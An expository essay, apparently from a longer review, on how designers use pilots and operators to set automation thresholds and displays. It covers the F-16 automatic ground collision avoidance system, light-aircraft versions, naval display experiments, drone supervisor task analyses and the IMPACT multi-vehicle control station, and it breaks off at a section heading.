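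Niedober and colleagues also conclude from the time line that no warning system can be free of nuisance, because a pilot needs at least two seconds to respond to a warning and pilots regard anything earlier than 1.5 seconds as a nuisance. The designers therefore had to automate the recovery. The conclusion goes slightly further than the evidence, because the test pilots showed when they would start a violent manoeuvre, which is not quite the same as when they would object to a sound or a light. A pilot might tolerate a discreet signal at three seconds but resent losing the controls at two, and the system's own display depends on that difference.

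### The pull-up and the chevrons

The designers chose a recovery much like the one F-16 pilots already knew from air force training. The aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times the normal force. Flight evaluations and pilots' comments confirmed that this was acceptable, and the test pilots later told Lyons and colleagues that the manoeuvre's familiarity made them trust the system more. Unlike someone directing drones from a distance, a pilot on board feels everything the automation does and could easily mistake an unfamiliar movement close to the ground for a malfunction.

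According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the test team at first let the pilot override the system at all times because pilots insisted on final authority, but extensive testing and talks with F-22 test pilots changed that attitude. However, the trade publication Airforce Technology reports that the pilot can stop a recovery at any time.

The other choice concerned what the pilot sees before a takeover. The F-16 has a head-up display, a glass panel that shows flight information in the pilot's forward view. When Auto-GCAS detects a possible collision, two chevrons, or arrowheads, appear on the left and right of the display. They move towards each other as the danger grows and meet 1.5 seconds before the last possible recovery, when the system pulls up. Pilots can see a takeover coming and recover the aircraft themselves first if they prefer.

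In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues report a heated debate among test pilots over whether the chevrons should be on by default. Developmental test pilots, who check that a new system works as designed, typically wanted them off, while operational test pilots, who judge how it will perform in service, typically wanted them on.

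The objection was that a display showing how close the aircraft is to an automatic pull-up also shows how much lower the pilot can go. A pilot trying to stay hidden behind hills could use the chevrons as a gauge and fly with them almost touching. That would violate the design's underlying assumption that pilots will fly as they did before they had the system. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment in which only some pilots would have chevrons, with altitude as one of the measures. This would be a good way to settle the argument, because both groups of test pilots were predicting other people's behaviour.

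The risk comes from Auto-GCAS itself as well as from the chevrons. Three of the 15 pilots in the study said that having Auto-GCAS at all would change the way they flew, and one reported having felt more comfortable flying lower with it. Fighter pilots look for an advantage in everything they are given, so some might well treat the system as permission to take more risk.

### Interviews with 15 test pilots

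The 15 pilots had all flown with Auto-GCAS and worked with it for a median of two and a half years. They completed an online survey and then gave interviews lasting 20 to 60 minutes. Lyons and colleagues identified four main reasons for trusting the system. The most important was that it avoided false alarms, and the others were its reliability in tests, the familiar manoeuvre and the warning from the chevrons. Pilots said it did not pull up sooner than they would have themselves.

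Most of the pilots were comfortable with level 7 on a ten-point scale of automation, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. Their training teaches them to rely on themselves, but they gave this answer after seeing the system work many times. The 11 pilots who completed a graph of trust against capability tended to place their initial trust well below the level the system deserved, and their trust after gaining experience only slightly below it.

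Some pilots thought that Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they did not need it themselves. If squadron pilots think the same way, many could leave it off. Pilots also said they would trust a new technology more if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did. Rumours had some influence too, including one that the system had failed in a crash, when the aircraft did not have it installed.

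The researchers asked the engineers the same question about levels of automation. Of the 15 engineers, 80 per cent chose level 7 for themselves, and 46 per cent predicted that pilots would choose it. Niedober and colleagues take this as a sign that the designers understood the users. Most of the engineers did share the pilots' most common answer, but more than half failed to predict it, even after working closely with pilots. This seems to support asking pilots directly more than it supports relying on engineers who know them well.

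The interviews show why these pilots came to trust the system, but not how common their views are elsewhere or whether any one feature caused the trust. Koltai and colleagues warn that choosing people who had helped develop and test Auto-GCAS may have biased the results in its favour. The research team wasn't fully independent either, since Mark Skoog, who co-authored all three papers on the interviews and surveys, had worked on the nuisance criteria in the 1990s.

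Koltai and colleagues called for a field study of squadron pilots once the system entered service, which the air force had scheduled for the summer of 2014, to learn whether pilots would switch it off or depend on it too much. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, count eleven fighter pilots saved, based on a 2021 source. These rescues are strong evidence that the recovery works outside a test programme, and each of those pilots had evidently left the system on. The count does not show how many other pilots turn it off, how often it pulls up unnecessarily, or whether any pilots now fly lower because of it.

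### Test pilots as stand-ins for ordinary pilots

Test pilots differ from squadron pilots much as the first five Dallas/Fort Worth controllers differed from their colleagues. They are a small, selected group, and they know the developers. They also have special training in flying close to an aircraft's limits and in doubting new equipment.

This matters less for the 1.5-second threshold than one might expect. Test pilots are probably calmer near the ground than most pilots, so they would tend to pull up later. A system built around their limits would rarely act before an ordinary pilot had begun to feel uneasy, as the second rule requires. An ordinary pilot's slower reactions also do less harm, because the computer flies the recovery. However, acting later leaves less room for errors in the map and the sensors. The test pilots were also expecting the hill, and a squadron pilot concentrating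 on a target might disagree about when a takeover counts as interference. The single figure of 1.5 seconds hides how much individual pilots varied.

Test pilots are a much weaker guide to whether operational pilots will accept Auto-GCAS. They had years to get used to the system, could question its engineers and had seen the data, while a newly qualified F-16 pilot might have only a briefing and a few stories from other pilots.

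Civil aviation faced the same problem after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with the other cockpit alerts the same fault would set off. A special committee that reviewed the certification process recommended tests with several kinds of failure and with "trained pilots who reflect the anticipated end-users of the product".

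The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) turned that recommendation into practical advice in *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025). During development, it suggests usually putting the manufacturer's test pilots first, because they know the aircraft well and can spot technical problems, and operational pilots last. For certification tests, it suggests nearly the reverse, with operational pilots first and developmental test pilots last. But GAMA gives operational pilots a higher priority in early work on what the interface needs to do, because involving them then helps to avoid late and costly changes like those the FAA faced with STARS.

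GAMA also describes a "naïve pilot", someone who had no part in developing the system and does not know what the test will contain. A test pilot who helped design the system or write the scenarios should not be a participant. The sample should include both pilots close to the minimum flying hours for the aircraft and pilots with more than 3,000 hours. Participants need enough training that the testers can rule out unfamiliarity as the cause of a mistake, but the training should not dwell on a particular alert, or the crews will be waiting for it.

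By these standards, the Auto-GCAS team chose suitable people to set the threshold but not to predict whether squadrons would accept the system. The comparison is a little unfair, because the advice is recent, voluntary and written for civil aircraft. Representative pilots can reveal the mistakes ordinary pilots make, but the advice recommends only three to five crews for a certification test, which is too few to catch most uncommon mistakes. If one crew in ten would misunderstand an alert, a test with five crews has about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one such crew (1 − 0.9⁵), and a test with three has a 27 per cent chance.

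### A version for light aircraft

Hook and colleagues estimate that a ground collision system could prevent up to 26 per cent of fatal accidents in general aviation, which includes private and training flights, or about 110 deaths a year in the United States. The F-16's solution does not transfer directly to light aircraft, because their certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g and so cannot copy its 5-g pull-up. NASA's version for light aircraft instead checks three escape routes, a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side, and waits until only one is still safe, which gives the pilot more time before the system has to act.

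Hook and colleagues tested this software for the FAA in two ways, using the Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft. First they simulated more than 60,000 dangerous situations, varying speed, bank angle, wind, terrain and other conditions. The system prevented a crash in 98.45 per cent of them. Many of the failures occurred when the aircraft was in steep mountains and near its minimum flying speed.

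Then they ran the software on records of real flights by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys, near Los Angeles, to see when it would have taken over. The records covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours from January to April 2021. The system would have activated at least once on 34.05 per cent of the segments. In total, it would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice per flight hour.

The two results are connected, because a system that acts early always has room to spare and so will prevent nearly every crash. In the simulations, most activations did occur with a comfortable gap between the aircraft and the ground. The software looks almost finished if judged by protection alone, but it falls short on the designers' second rule, because many owners would probably switch it off.

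Most of the unneeded activations happened near runways, where every normal flight has to come close to the ground. The software already ignored threats inside a rectangle around each known runway, which raised the share of flights without an activation from 40 to 66 per cent in the March data. Many of the remaining activations happened just outside the rectangle, often during touch-and-goes, when a takeover could itself be dangerous. In a touch-and-go, a student lands and takes off again without stopping. A flying instructor could have told the designers that students do this many times an hour and don't always line up neatly with the runway.

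The 34 per cent figure is uncertain. The aircraft had broadcast their position and speed at most about once a second, so the researchers had to estimate bank angle and ignore the wind. Some records contained false altitudes, and satellite positions sometimes placed an aircraft beside the runway it was using. On reviewing individual flights, the researchers judged some activations to be justified, including several during practice emergency landings away from a runway. The records have a great advantage over a test programme because they show what ordinary pilots do, but nobody asked the pilots which interventions they would have minded.

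A separate flight-test campaign gave a much more favourable result. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few nuisance activations in 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, including low flying and operations around airports. The campaign used a different version of the software, which may explain much of the gap. The flying also differed. The team included test pilots who had worked on the F-16 and F-35 systems, and planned test flights are unlikely to resemble a student's repeated practice landings.

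LeClair and colleagues propose that a light-aircraft system should cause no more than one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours when cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains, and no more than one per ten hours when flying continuously low over them. Two activations an hour would be 20 times the second limit, although neither limit was written for flying around an airport.

They also take a lesson from the 737 MAX that supports the first of the three rules. A system that prevents crashes may also cause some, so showing that it prevents them is not enough. They suggest a risk ratio, which is the risk of collision when the system is fitted divided by the risk when it is not. Suppose that 100 aircraft would hit the ground without the system. With it, ten crash in circumstances it was not designed to handle, two crash despite its intervention, and another crashes because the system took over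 when nothing was wrong. The ratio is 13/100, or 0.13. Anything below 1 is an improvement overall, but regulators are likely to be much less forgiving of the one crash that the system caused than of the two it failed to prevent.

The 1.5-second threshold does not seem to suit these pilots. LeClair and colleagues judge that a takeover with 4 to 10 seconds of reaction time left would be acceptable for a civilian pilot who is disoriented and unaware of the danger. Military flight testers class anything above 8 seconds as routine and require a trusted automatic recovery system only below 1.5 seconds. The civilian range is based on limited flight-test observations and comparisons with other warning systems. It also applies to a pilot who needs help, whereas the F-16 tests measured what an alert pilot would tolerate. A student who is aware of the runway may find a takeover with 10 seconds left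 much too early.

Measuring that would require a civilian version of the 1997 tests, presumably in a simulator, because flying amateur pilots toward real terrain would be too dangerous. Participants need not be hard to find. In *How Usability Testing Resulted in Improvements to Ground Collision Software*, Lamarr, Chinske and colleagues recruited pilots for a usability study of NASA's light-aircraft software at the 2015 Oshkosh air show in Wisconsin, which had about 550,000 visitors. Pilots who try out safety software at an air show are probably keener on technology than most, but they are much closer to the eventual users than a test pilot from Edwards Air Force Base.

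## Drone crews asked about information needs instead of display preferences

The Auto-GCAS team timed pilots' pull-ups instead of asking them for a number of seconds. Researchers studying displays for the US Navy found a similar reason to be careful about asking people what they prefer. People liked realistic three-dimensional (3-D) screens and expected to do better with them, but did worse on many tasks. One of these researchers, Harvey Smallman, later helped interview drone crews about a supervisor's job that did not yet exist. The interviewers asked the crews what they would need to know and deliberately did not ask what the screen should look like.

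### Naive realism

*Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) defines the term as misplaced faith in people's ability to take information from a realistic display. A typical example is a perspective view of a sea battle with realistic miniature ships and aircraft. A less obvious example is a gauge that shows only its current value. It represents time realistically, because the reading changes as the machine does, but the operator can't see what the reading was a minute ago.

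According to Smallman and St. John, people have this faith because they feel that they take in a whole scene at once, accurately and without effort, and so assume that a screen only has to imitate it. But the brain samples little of the scene and fills in the rest with assumptions, some of them wrong. In a perspective view, for example, depth shrinks with distance faster than width does, but people judge depth as if both shrank at the same rate, so they underestimate distances more and more towards the back of the scene. People don't learn to correct this error in daily life because it isn't apparent within arm's reach, where they constantly check their judgement by touching things.

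This mistake appeared in 71 per cent of the line drawings by a large sample of psychology students, and even in an expert's diagrams for a textbook on perception. The textbook is only one example, but it suggests why working experience may do little to prevent the mistake. Knowing which aircraft are dangerous doesn't give naval officers any special knowledge of how vision works. If an officer misjudged the gap between two aircraft at the back of a 3-D display, nothing on the screen would reveal the mistake.

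### Symbols and realistic icons

In *Searching for Tracks Imaged as Symbols or Realistic Icons*, Smallman, Oonk and colleagues (2001) tested the miniature ships and aircraft on 32 paid students who did not know military symbols. Each student searched scenes of 48 ships and aircraft for six that matched a description, such as fighters. Eight students used each of four displays. Each display showed either a flat, map-like view or a 3-D perspective view, with either realistic icons or standard military symbols, which mark a bomber with a B.

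Students found the right type of craft about five seconds faster with symbols than with icons, and made about a thirteenth as many errors. Most of the problems came from the display that combined icons with perspective, where the error rate was over 20 per cent when students searched by type and over 36 per cent when they searched by heading. The other three displays averaged about 2 per cent errors for heading searches.

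Part of the explanation is that real fighters and bombers look alike, so accurate pictures of them do too, whereas designers can make symbols as different as they like. In a perspective view, an icon's outline also has to show the aircraft's type, its heading and whether it is climbing, and viewers mix these up. For example, an aircraft flying level to the north-east can look like one climbing to the east.

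Realistic icons did help with some searches. In the flat view, students found aircraft on a given heading about five seconds faster with icons, plausibly because an aircraft-shaped outline points where the aircraft is going. They also found aircraft at a given speed faster with icons in both views, but a second experiment did not establish why. In response, Smallman and colleagues designed a hybrid, a symbol inside an aircraft-shaped outline that turns with the heading. People who liked the icons were therefore partly right, though not about the perspective view.

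Another laboratory had reported an advantage for perspective itself, after people there took less time to find descending aircraft on a 3-D display with icons than on a flat one with symbols. However, the flat display hid the rate of climb or descent until the user selected an aircraft, while the 3-D display always showed it. In the second experiment, with 32 different students, Smallman and colleagues varied these features separately. Having to point at an aircraft to see its details made a search 11.6 seconds slower. When both displays showed altitude and climb in equivalent ways, searches were 4.4 seconds faster on the flat one.

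Tactical decision making on a warship also depends on how quickly an officer gains situation awareness, which is knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Promoting Rapid Situation Awareness in Tactical Displays* reports an experiment in which three groups of 13 people watched a nine-minute air-defence scenario. The researchers measured the most basic part of situation awareness by stopping the scenario every 30 seconds and asking about four aircraft or ships chosen at random. The group with the 3-D display started at a third of the level of the group with flat symbols and took four minutes to catch up, which is longer than the three minutes and 40 seconds the Vincennes team had to decide whether to fire.

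The 3-D group improved fastest. It also had an advantage on details such as altitude, which its icons showed openly but the flat displays kept in pop-up boxes. A 3-D view can therefore help if the alternative is a flat display that hides these details. It is probably better, though, to show them openly on a flat display, as the track profile on the Navy's air-defence display did with a graph.

### An instant replay that slowed people down

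An officer who leaves the screen for two minutes has to find out what changed. One appealing solution is a button that replays the missed period at high speed. Replay is familiar from video and shows events as they happened. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes cite what they admit is anecdotal evidence that many human factors professionals expected it to work.

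They tested it on 35 members of the public in five groups. Each person watched about 50 aircraft on a simulated naval display in three 15-minute scenarios and reported significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft turning towards the ship or suddenly losing height. Each scenario had about 36 such changes. The screen went blank five times per scenario, for either 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

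One group had no aid. A second had a button that replayed events since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed. A third had a table, called CHEX, in which the software listed each change as it happened. Selecting an entry highlighted the aircraft on the map. The times below are the average times taken to report a change correctly, excluding time when the screen was blank.

| Aid | Change during normal watching | Change during an interruption |
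|---|---|---|
| None | 17 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Replay button | 22 seconds | 32 seconds |
| CHEX table | 1 second | 10 seconds |

People with the table missed no changes. The replay button was worse than having no aid, because watching the replay took time and people still missed the changes. Yet they pressed the button as often in the last scenario as in the first, about 31 times, or roughly six times per interruption.

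The other two groups had small red triangles marking aircraft that had changed. One group saw the triangles only during replays, while the other saw them on the live display until they reported the change. The live triangles led to few missed changes but more wrong reports than any other aid. People often guessed, because a triangle showed which aircraft had changed but not how.

The comparison between the table and the replay button is slightly unfair, because the software behind the table detected every change correctly. A real system would miss some changes and list others that didn't matter. St. John and colleagues had also developed the table themselves. Neither objection affects the more surprising result, which is the comparison between the replay button and no aid. The experiment is weaker evidence about preference, because each person had only one aid. Someone with only a replay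 button might keep pressing it without thinking it very good.

During their work for the Navy, the researchers heard users praise realistic icons, but they ran the search and replay experiments with students and members of the public rather than naval personnel. So the evidence that these displays work badly is stronger than the evidence that experienced officers would choose them anyway. Officers already know the symbols, so they would probably benefit from them at least as much as the students did. They might do better with replay, because they would have a better idea of which aircraft to watch.

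### The collision alert that pilots misunderstood

Opinion and performance can also differ over a two-word instruction. *Human Factors Lessons Learned* describes a test, published by Boucek and colleagues in 1985, in which pilots got "Don't Climb" alerts wrong half the time. The pilots presumably knew what the words meant, but they had only seconds to work out what the instruction left them free to do and move the controls correctly.

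A later alert, "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust", caused a similar problem. Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated a version of the software that was meant to prevent "wrong way" responses to this alert by using a new instruction to level off. The laboratory ran more than eight million simulated encounters based on recorded American traffic, including some in which one pilot ignored the system. Such simulations can test whether two aircraft will miss each other if their pilots react in a given way, but testing how pilots will react to the wording requires real pilots.

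AJOT's *Pilots mishandle mid air crash warnings european report finds* describes a study of 1,184 collision alerts over 12 months by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Pilots followed the correct procedure in only 38 per cent of cases. They did slightly better when the system told them to level off, but still moved the wrong way in about 40 per cent of those cases. The wording of the alerts may be at fault, though training and surprise could also be responsible. The results suggest that asking pilots whether an instruction is clear would be a poor substitute for testing it.

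### Planning a job with no existing workers

In 2012, two or three people typically flew one drone. The US Defense Department wanted a single supervisor, helped by much better automation, to manage several drones on several missions. Nobody held this job yet, so Cook and Smallman could not test with representative users, as GAMA recommends.

Cook and Smallman reasoned that much of the work would stay the same even if machines did more of it. A person or a machine would still have to notice an overheating engine and decide whether to bring the drone home. Existing crews could describe that work. The researchers left the choice of display formats to human factors specialists, citing Smallman's research on naive realism as the reason.

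The researchers interviewed 27 experts, all unpaid volunteers, over four months. Of these, 22 had flown drones or operated unmanned boats, 19 had operated their cameras and other sensors, and 11 had commanded missions. Many had done more than one of these jobs. Their experience ranged from one to 14 years. The researchers brought the results from each group of experts to the next, so that busy people did not have to repeat work that earlier groups had done.

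The first stage produced a role-task matrix, a grid of the work that crews do during a mission. Its rows were the vehicle operator, the sensor operator and the mission commander, and its columns were monitoring, detecting, assessing and deciding. The vehicle operator, for example, detects a fault, assesses whether fixing it is possible and worthwhile, and decides whether to continue. The researchers drafted the grid from earlier studies and military documents. They put it on sticky notes on a large sheet of paper, partly to show the experts that they could rearrange it. Six experts corrected the tasks and their wording.

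The grid described goals, such as detecting problems with the vehicle's health, and left out the controls of particular aircraft, which would change. The interviews also confirmed that sensor operators usually try to keep the picture above an acceptable level and watch for signs that it will get worse, rather than try to get the best possible picture. A display that helped them perfect the picture would support a task they rarely do.

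### A five-step scale for dividing the work

The second stage dealt with task allocation, the decision about which parts of a job go to the person, the automation or both. Researchers had designed the existing scales for engineers. Cook and Smallman made a simpler one with five steps. The table applies it to detecting a fault in a drone.

| Step | What the automation does | What the operator does |
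|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully human | Nothing | Watches the readings and finds every problem |
| 2. Human delegated | Reports every reading outside its limits | Reviews them all and decides which matter |
| 3. Human supervised | Reports a selection of these readings | Approves or dismisses each one |
| 4. Nearly autonomous | Decides which readings matter | Can dismiss an alert within a set time |
| 5. Fully autonomous | Decides which readings matter | Cannot review or dismiss the decision |

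The interviewers first explained the scale with an imaginary supermarket checkout, so that the experts would not dwell on what existing drone software could do. They described machines that helped to scan and add up the shopping to different degrees, from a first step where a cashier might do everything to a fifth where a machine might charge the customer without anyone being able to correct the bill. They also discussed how each step might affect speed, accuracy and customer service.

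Thirteen experts from a commercial drone company then coloured in printed copies of the grid with highlighters, once for current practice and once for the ideal arrangement about 20 years ahead. The interviewers suggested giving more work to people when a task needed long experience, when the right action depended on the situation, or when failure could kill someone. Tasks that required a person to process a lot of data at once were better candidates for automation.

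The experts marked most current tasks as fully human, including everything the mission commander did. Their ratings for future tasks covered the whole scale. They expected automation to take on much more of the detecting and assessing for vehicles and sensors, but wanted people to do more of the deciding and much of the mission commander's work, such as noticing that an event might leave a customer dissatisfied. They also wanted more human approval for more critical events.

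This division is sensible, but the interviewers had partly suggested it. Before the experts picked up their highlighters, the interviewers told them that a human supervisor would always be critical and that automation should assist people instead of replacing them. They also supplied the criteria that favoured people for dangerous decisions. The experts' answers are therefore more informative about individual tasks than about the general principle that people should keep the important decisions.

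The answers also came from a group discussion among people from one company, and the paper does not report how much they disagreed. Drone crews had a stake in the outcome because the Defense Department planned for one person to do the work of two or three, although the researchers stressed in every interview that the automation would be a colleague and not a replacement. The controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth had taken months to mention their worries about job cuts, and a single interview gave drone crews little time to raise any such worries.

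### Which information must be visible at once

The researchers then focused on detection, because the experts thought automation could help most there. Eight instructors from a large US Air Force drone training centre reviewed two lists: the information software would need to detect a problem, and what the supervisor would need to know about any problem it detected, such as its type, severity and likely effect on the mission.

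For each item on the second list, the instructors said how readily available it had to be and in how much detail. They consistently wanted to see the general type of problem and its severity immediately. They were willing to look up other details when necessary, such as exactly how long the problem had lasted and how long it would probably continue. This distinction is useful when there are several drones to watch, because always showing ten facts about every problem would put 50 facts on the screen if five problems occurred at once.

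The instructors did not discuss whether severity should appear as a colour, a number or a position on a graph. Designers could later test which format people read fastest. Cook and Smallman report using a similar procedure for submarine control systems and industrial software.

### Pen marks on the screens

Some of the most convincing evidence was that crews already wrote on their screens with dry-erase markers. Some marks drew attention to an important reading, and others recorded a reading's starting value so the operator could compare it with the current one. Nuclear power plant operators had developed similar habits.

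A crew doesn't need imagination or a theory of displays to make a pen mark, and the mark shows that they needed a function badly enough to add it by hand. Here the missing function was a record of how a value had changed, which the displays on the Vincennes also lacked. One pilot trainer told the interviewers, "It feels like 90% of our training involves developing and teaching work-arounds". The percentage is obviously a guess, but the remark suggests that the software didn't give crews what they needed.

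The crews' existing alarms usually appeared after a problem had developed, and some, like the Reaper's altitude alert, left the pilot to find the cause. Cook and Smallman's early prototypes showed trends instead. Suppose an engine normally runs at 90 degrees, its alarm sounds at 120, and its temperature starts to rise by two degrees a minute. The alarm won't sound for 15 minutes. On a graph, the operator could see the rise after five minutes and would still have ten minutes to act.

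The change to trends came partly from the drone experts, who were already trying to catch problems early and whose pen marks showed how. The researchers also drew on interviews with people who supervise industrial plants and on research into perception. Trends avoid the kind of realism about time that Smallman had criticised in ordinary gauges. On a screen for many drones, however, harmless fluctuations might attract as much attention as real faults, a possibility the paper does not test.

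### What the experts had to imagine

Cook and Smallman acknowledge that current crews could not know what missions, vehicles or software the future supervisor would have. Crews also had little experience of using or trusting advanced automation. A pilot who has never had a reliable fault detector may ask to check all its findings, then stop checking after a month without mistakes. The Auto-GCAS pilots trusted the system much more once they had used it, so people's early answers about how much automation they want may change.

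The researchers tried to reduce this problem by recruiting people with varied experience and asking about familiar tasks. They did not measure anyone's performance, so the interviews show what experts thought a supervisor would need, but not whether this information would help a supervisor notice more faults or manage more drones. Testing that would require working control stations, which other teams later built.

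The distinction between information needs and display preferences also has a problem. An instructor who says that the duration of a fault can stay hidden until someone asks for it is predicting how much the delay will matter, and people may be bad at that too. Smallman's earlier research found that people overestimated their ability to spot changes and underestimated how much a list of changes would help. In the search experiment, hiding details until the user pointed at an aircraft added 11.6 seconds. The delay would probably be shorter for a drone supervisor, because looking up one fault is easier than searching among 48 tracks, but it might still matter in an emergency.

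Experts seem more likely to be right about what information crews need than about how to display it. They have seen what happens when a crew learns of a fault too late, and can say which facts would have changed the decision. But they have seldom seen the same fault on two different displays, so they have less basis for comparing formats.

### MITRE's interview guide

In *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) set out a more general method for the MITRE Corporation. Like Cook and Smallman, they ask experts about automation that does not exist yet, but they rely more on the experts' memories. The standard interview takes 90 minutes. In the first 30, the interviewer describes the planned system and asks about the expert's three to five main tasks and current use of automation. The interviewer also asks briefly about a difficult event, such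 as a time when communications were poor and nobody was sure what was going on.

Interviewers spend the remaining hour on more specific questions, many of which also call for real examples. They ask, for instance, whether the expert remembers being confused about what a system was doing, and what the expert would not want a robot colleague to do. The guide advises interviewers to listen for conditions, because an expert who says a feature would be great "as long as" something is true has named a requirement.

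The guide also covers how to turn interview answers into requirements that an engineer can build to. Analysts sort the answers into the ten themes from MITRE's earlier review of research, such as observability and directability, and use them to adapt a list of general requirements. In interviews about an army planning tool, one expert wondered whether the software's travel times assumed that units would use roads or drive across country. McDermott and colleagues file this under observability. The resulting requirement might be for the tool to display which kind of travel it has assumed. Another expert did not want a change of orders to alert the whole staff when it affected only one section, which suggests a rule about who receives each alert.

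Questions about past events avoid some of the guesswork in Cook and Smallman's method, since an expert can describe a confusing moment without predicting anything. But they also tie the answers to old equipment. A pilot's worst memories may involve a fault that the new system cannot have, and nobody has yet experienced the new system's own faults. For interviews limited to an hour, the guide suggests shortening or dropping the questions about current automation and the difficult event, which removes some of the answers that draw most directly on experience.

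McDermott and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three to five people in each role, so a system with a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager needs at least nine. They call this a bare minimum, and even five people proved too few at Dallas/Fort Worth.

### NASA's walkthrough of drone deliveries

NASA had been working with Uber since early 2020 on delivering food by drone, but pandemic restrictions prevented the researchers from bringing people into a laboratory. *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations*, by Smith, Sadler and colleagues, describes how they instead led ten experts through a set of slides by video call. Each expert played the role of one operator supervising nine delivery drones over San Diego. The slides showed a map and a second screen with each drone's progress, battery and condition.

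There were four scenarios. In the first, nothing went wrong. In the second, one drone's battery failed and a backup took over. In the third, the authorities suddenly closed an area of airspace, affecting four drones, which the operator could reroute or send home. The last scenario combined both problems and affected five of the nine drones.

After each scenario, the experts rated how likely it was and how serious the result would be if the operator dealt with it successfully and if the operator did not. They also rated how soon somebody would have to act, from immediately to not at all, and how much automation they would be comfortable with. They then answered open questions about the displays and the division of work. A session lasted about 90 minutes, the same as a standard MITRE interview.

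The scenarios let the experts say how much automation they wanted in a specific situation, such as when four drones are heading for closed airspace and a fifth has lost a battery, which is easier than answering in general. But asking what level they are comfortable with is still asking for a preference, and people may not make the fewest mistakes at the level they find most comfortable.

The experts' experience also only partly matched the job. Together they had about 12,700 hours flying drones and about 28,900 hours in crewed aircraft. Much of the drone flying was military, often in combat. They knew a good deal about failures and crowded airspace, but the delivery operator's job was as new to them as the future supervisor's job was to Cook and Smallman's crews.

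The largest weakness was the use of slides. The researchers showed each screen when they expected an operator to look at it, and each step demonstrated what they expected the operator to do. An expert could point out that a warning was unclear, but could not miss it by looking at the wrong screen. The pace was unhurried, and anyone who lost track could go back to an earlier slide. Smith and colleagues intended the walkthrough as preparation for simulations in which operators would run the station themselves and choose where to look.

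## One operator directing many vehicles

Cook and Smallman could only ask drone crews to imagine supervising several aircraft at once, but the US Air Force Research Laboratory built a control station where people could try it. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) describe the station in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*. A single operator uses it to defend a military base with a dozen simulated vehicles. In the main experiment, four were in the air, four on the ground and four on the water.

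Simply giving one person more aircraft doesn't work well. When operators of the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone, tried to manage more than one in tests, they let drones enter uncleared airspace and overlooked faults. They also reported tunnel vision while dealing with problems.

### From a request to a flying drone

The IMPACT operator works mainly by calling plays. As in team sports, a play is a rehearsed move with a short name, and the operator normally has to supply only the name and a place. Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022), in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle*, give the example of watching a building from the air. With a few details filled in, it might go like this:

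1. A commander asks by text message for a look at a building. The operator right-clicks it on the map, sees a ring of icons for the plays that are possible there, and chooses air surveillance.
2. One program recommends a drone, taking account of flying time, fuel and conditions. Another works out the quickest route that avoids no-fly zones.
3. The route appears on the map as a dashed line, and a panel lists the details of the plan.
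4. The operator clicks a tick to approve the plan, or edits it first. For example, the operator may know that visibility has dropped and ask for a different sensor.
5. The line becomes solid and the drone sets off. Other software follows its progress and warns the operator if it will arrive late. The operator can still change the play, for instance by having the drone fly a figure of eight instead of a circle.

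An operator who dislikes the plan can also build one from scratch or steer the vehicle by hand. *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces* (Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues, 2021) emphasises this range, from manual to fully autonomous control, which the operator can set differently for each vehicle and task. Cook and Smallman's experts chose the level of autonomy for each task in advance, whereas IMPACT leaves the choice to the operator on duty, who knows more about the situation but has one more decision to make.

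### What the military experts supplied

The researchers ran several cognitive task analyses with base-defence experts and drone operators, and used the results to design the missions and the interfaces. The operator has to photograph all four sides of a building at set intervals, send a drone to scout ahead of a ground vehicle, and tell the commander how long it would take to arrange a show of force at Gate 3.

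Designing the station required two kinds of domain expert. Drone pilots know how long an aircraft can stay up and what its camera can see, and members of the security forces know which gates matter and what a patrol does when an unfamiliar boat approaches.

The displays also depended on human factors research. The shape of each vehicle symbol shows whether the vehicle flies, drives or floats, and each play has a simple icon, such as a line for watching a road or a square for watching an area. Frost and colleagues say that earlier research had found the task icons intuitive and easy to tell apart.

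Calhoun and colleagues later checked the station against design questions that transportation planning experts had compiled from their work on military airlift. The team concluded that the questions covered what a station like IMPACT needs, and that some of them would probably have led to similar displays. This is weak support for the design, because the team was judging its own work and already knew how it had turned out.

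### The experiments with six and twelve vehicles

Seven volunteers from a US Air Force base tried the first version, three of them drone pilots and four from the security forces. They had 13 plays and six vehicles. After about an hour of training, each worked through a 20-minute scenario and called roughly five plays. One ran out of time, leaving results from six. The researchers had no other system to compare the results with, and used the experiment mainly to find faults.

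Eight people with military experience tested the second version, including six drone pilots, a drone sensor operator and a base-defence expert. The station now had 25 plays and 12 vehicles. After a full day of training, each person completed four one-hour trials, two with IMPACT and two with a baseline system that represented the state of the art but had no plays. With each system, one mission was more complex than the other.

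The participants performed better with IMPACT on several measures, preferred it and rated it as more usable. They also needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to carry out a task, which is to be expected because a play replaces a series of separate commands. The comparison was fair in that every participant used both systems, but it tested IMPACT as a whole, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the plays, the displays or the experts' advice. The study was also limited to eight people working in simulation.

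### Three ways to call a play

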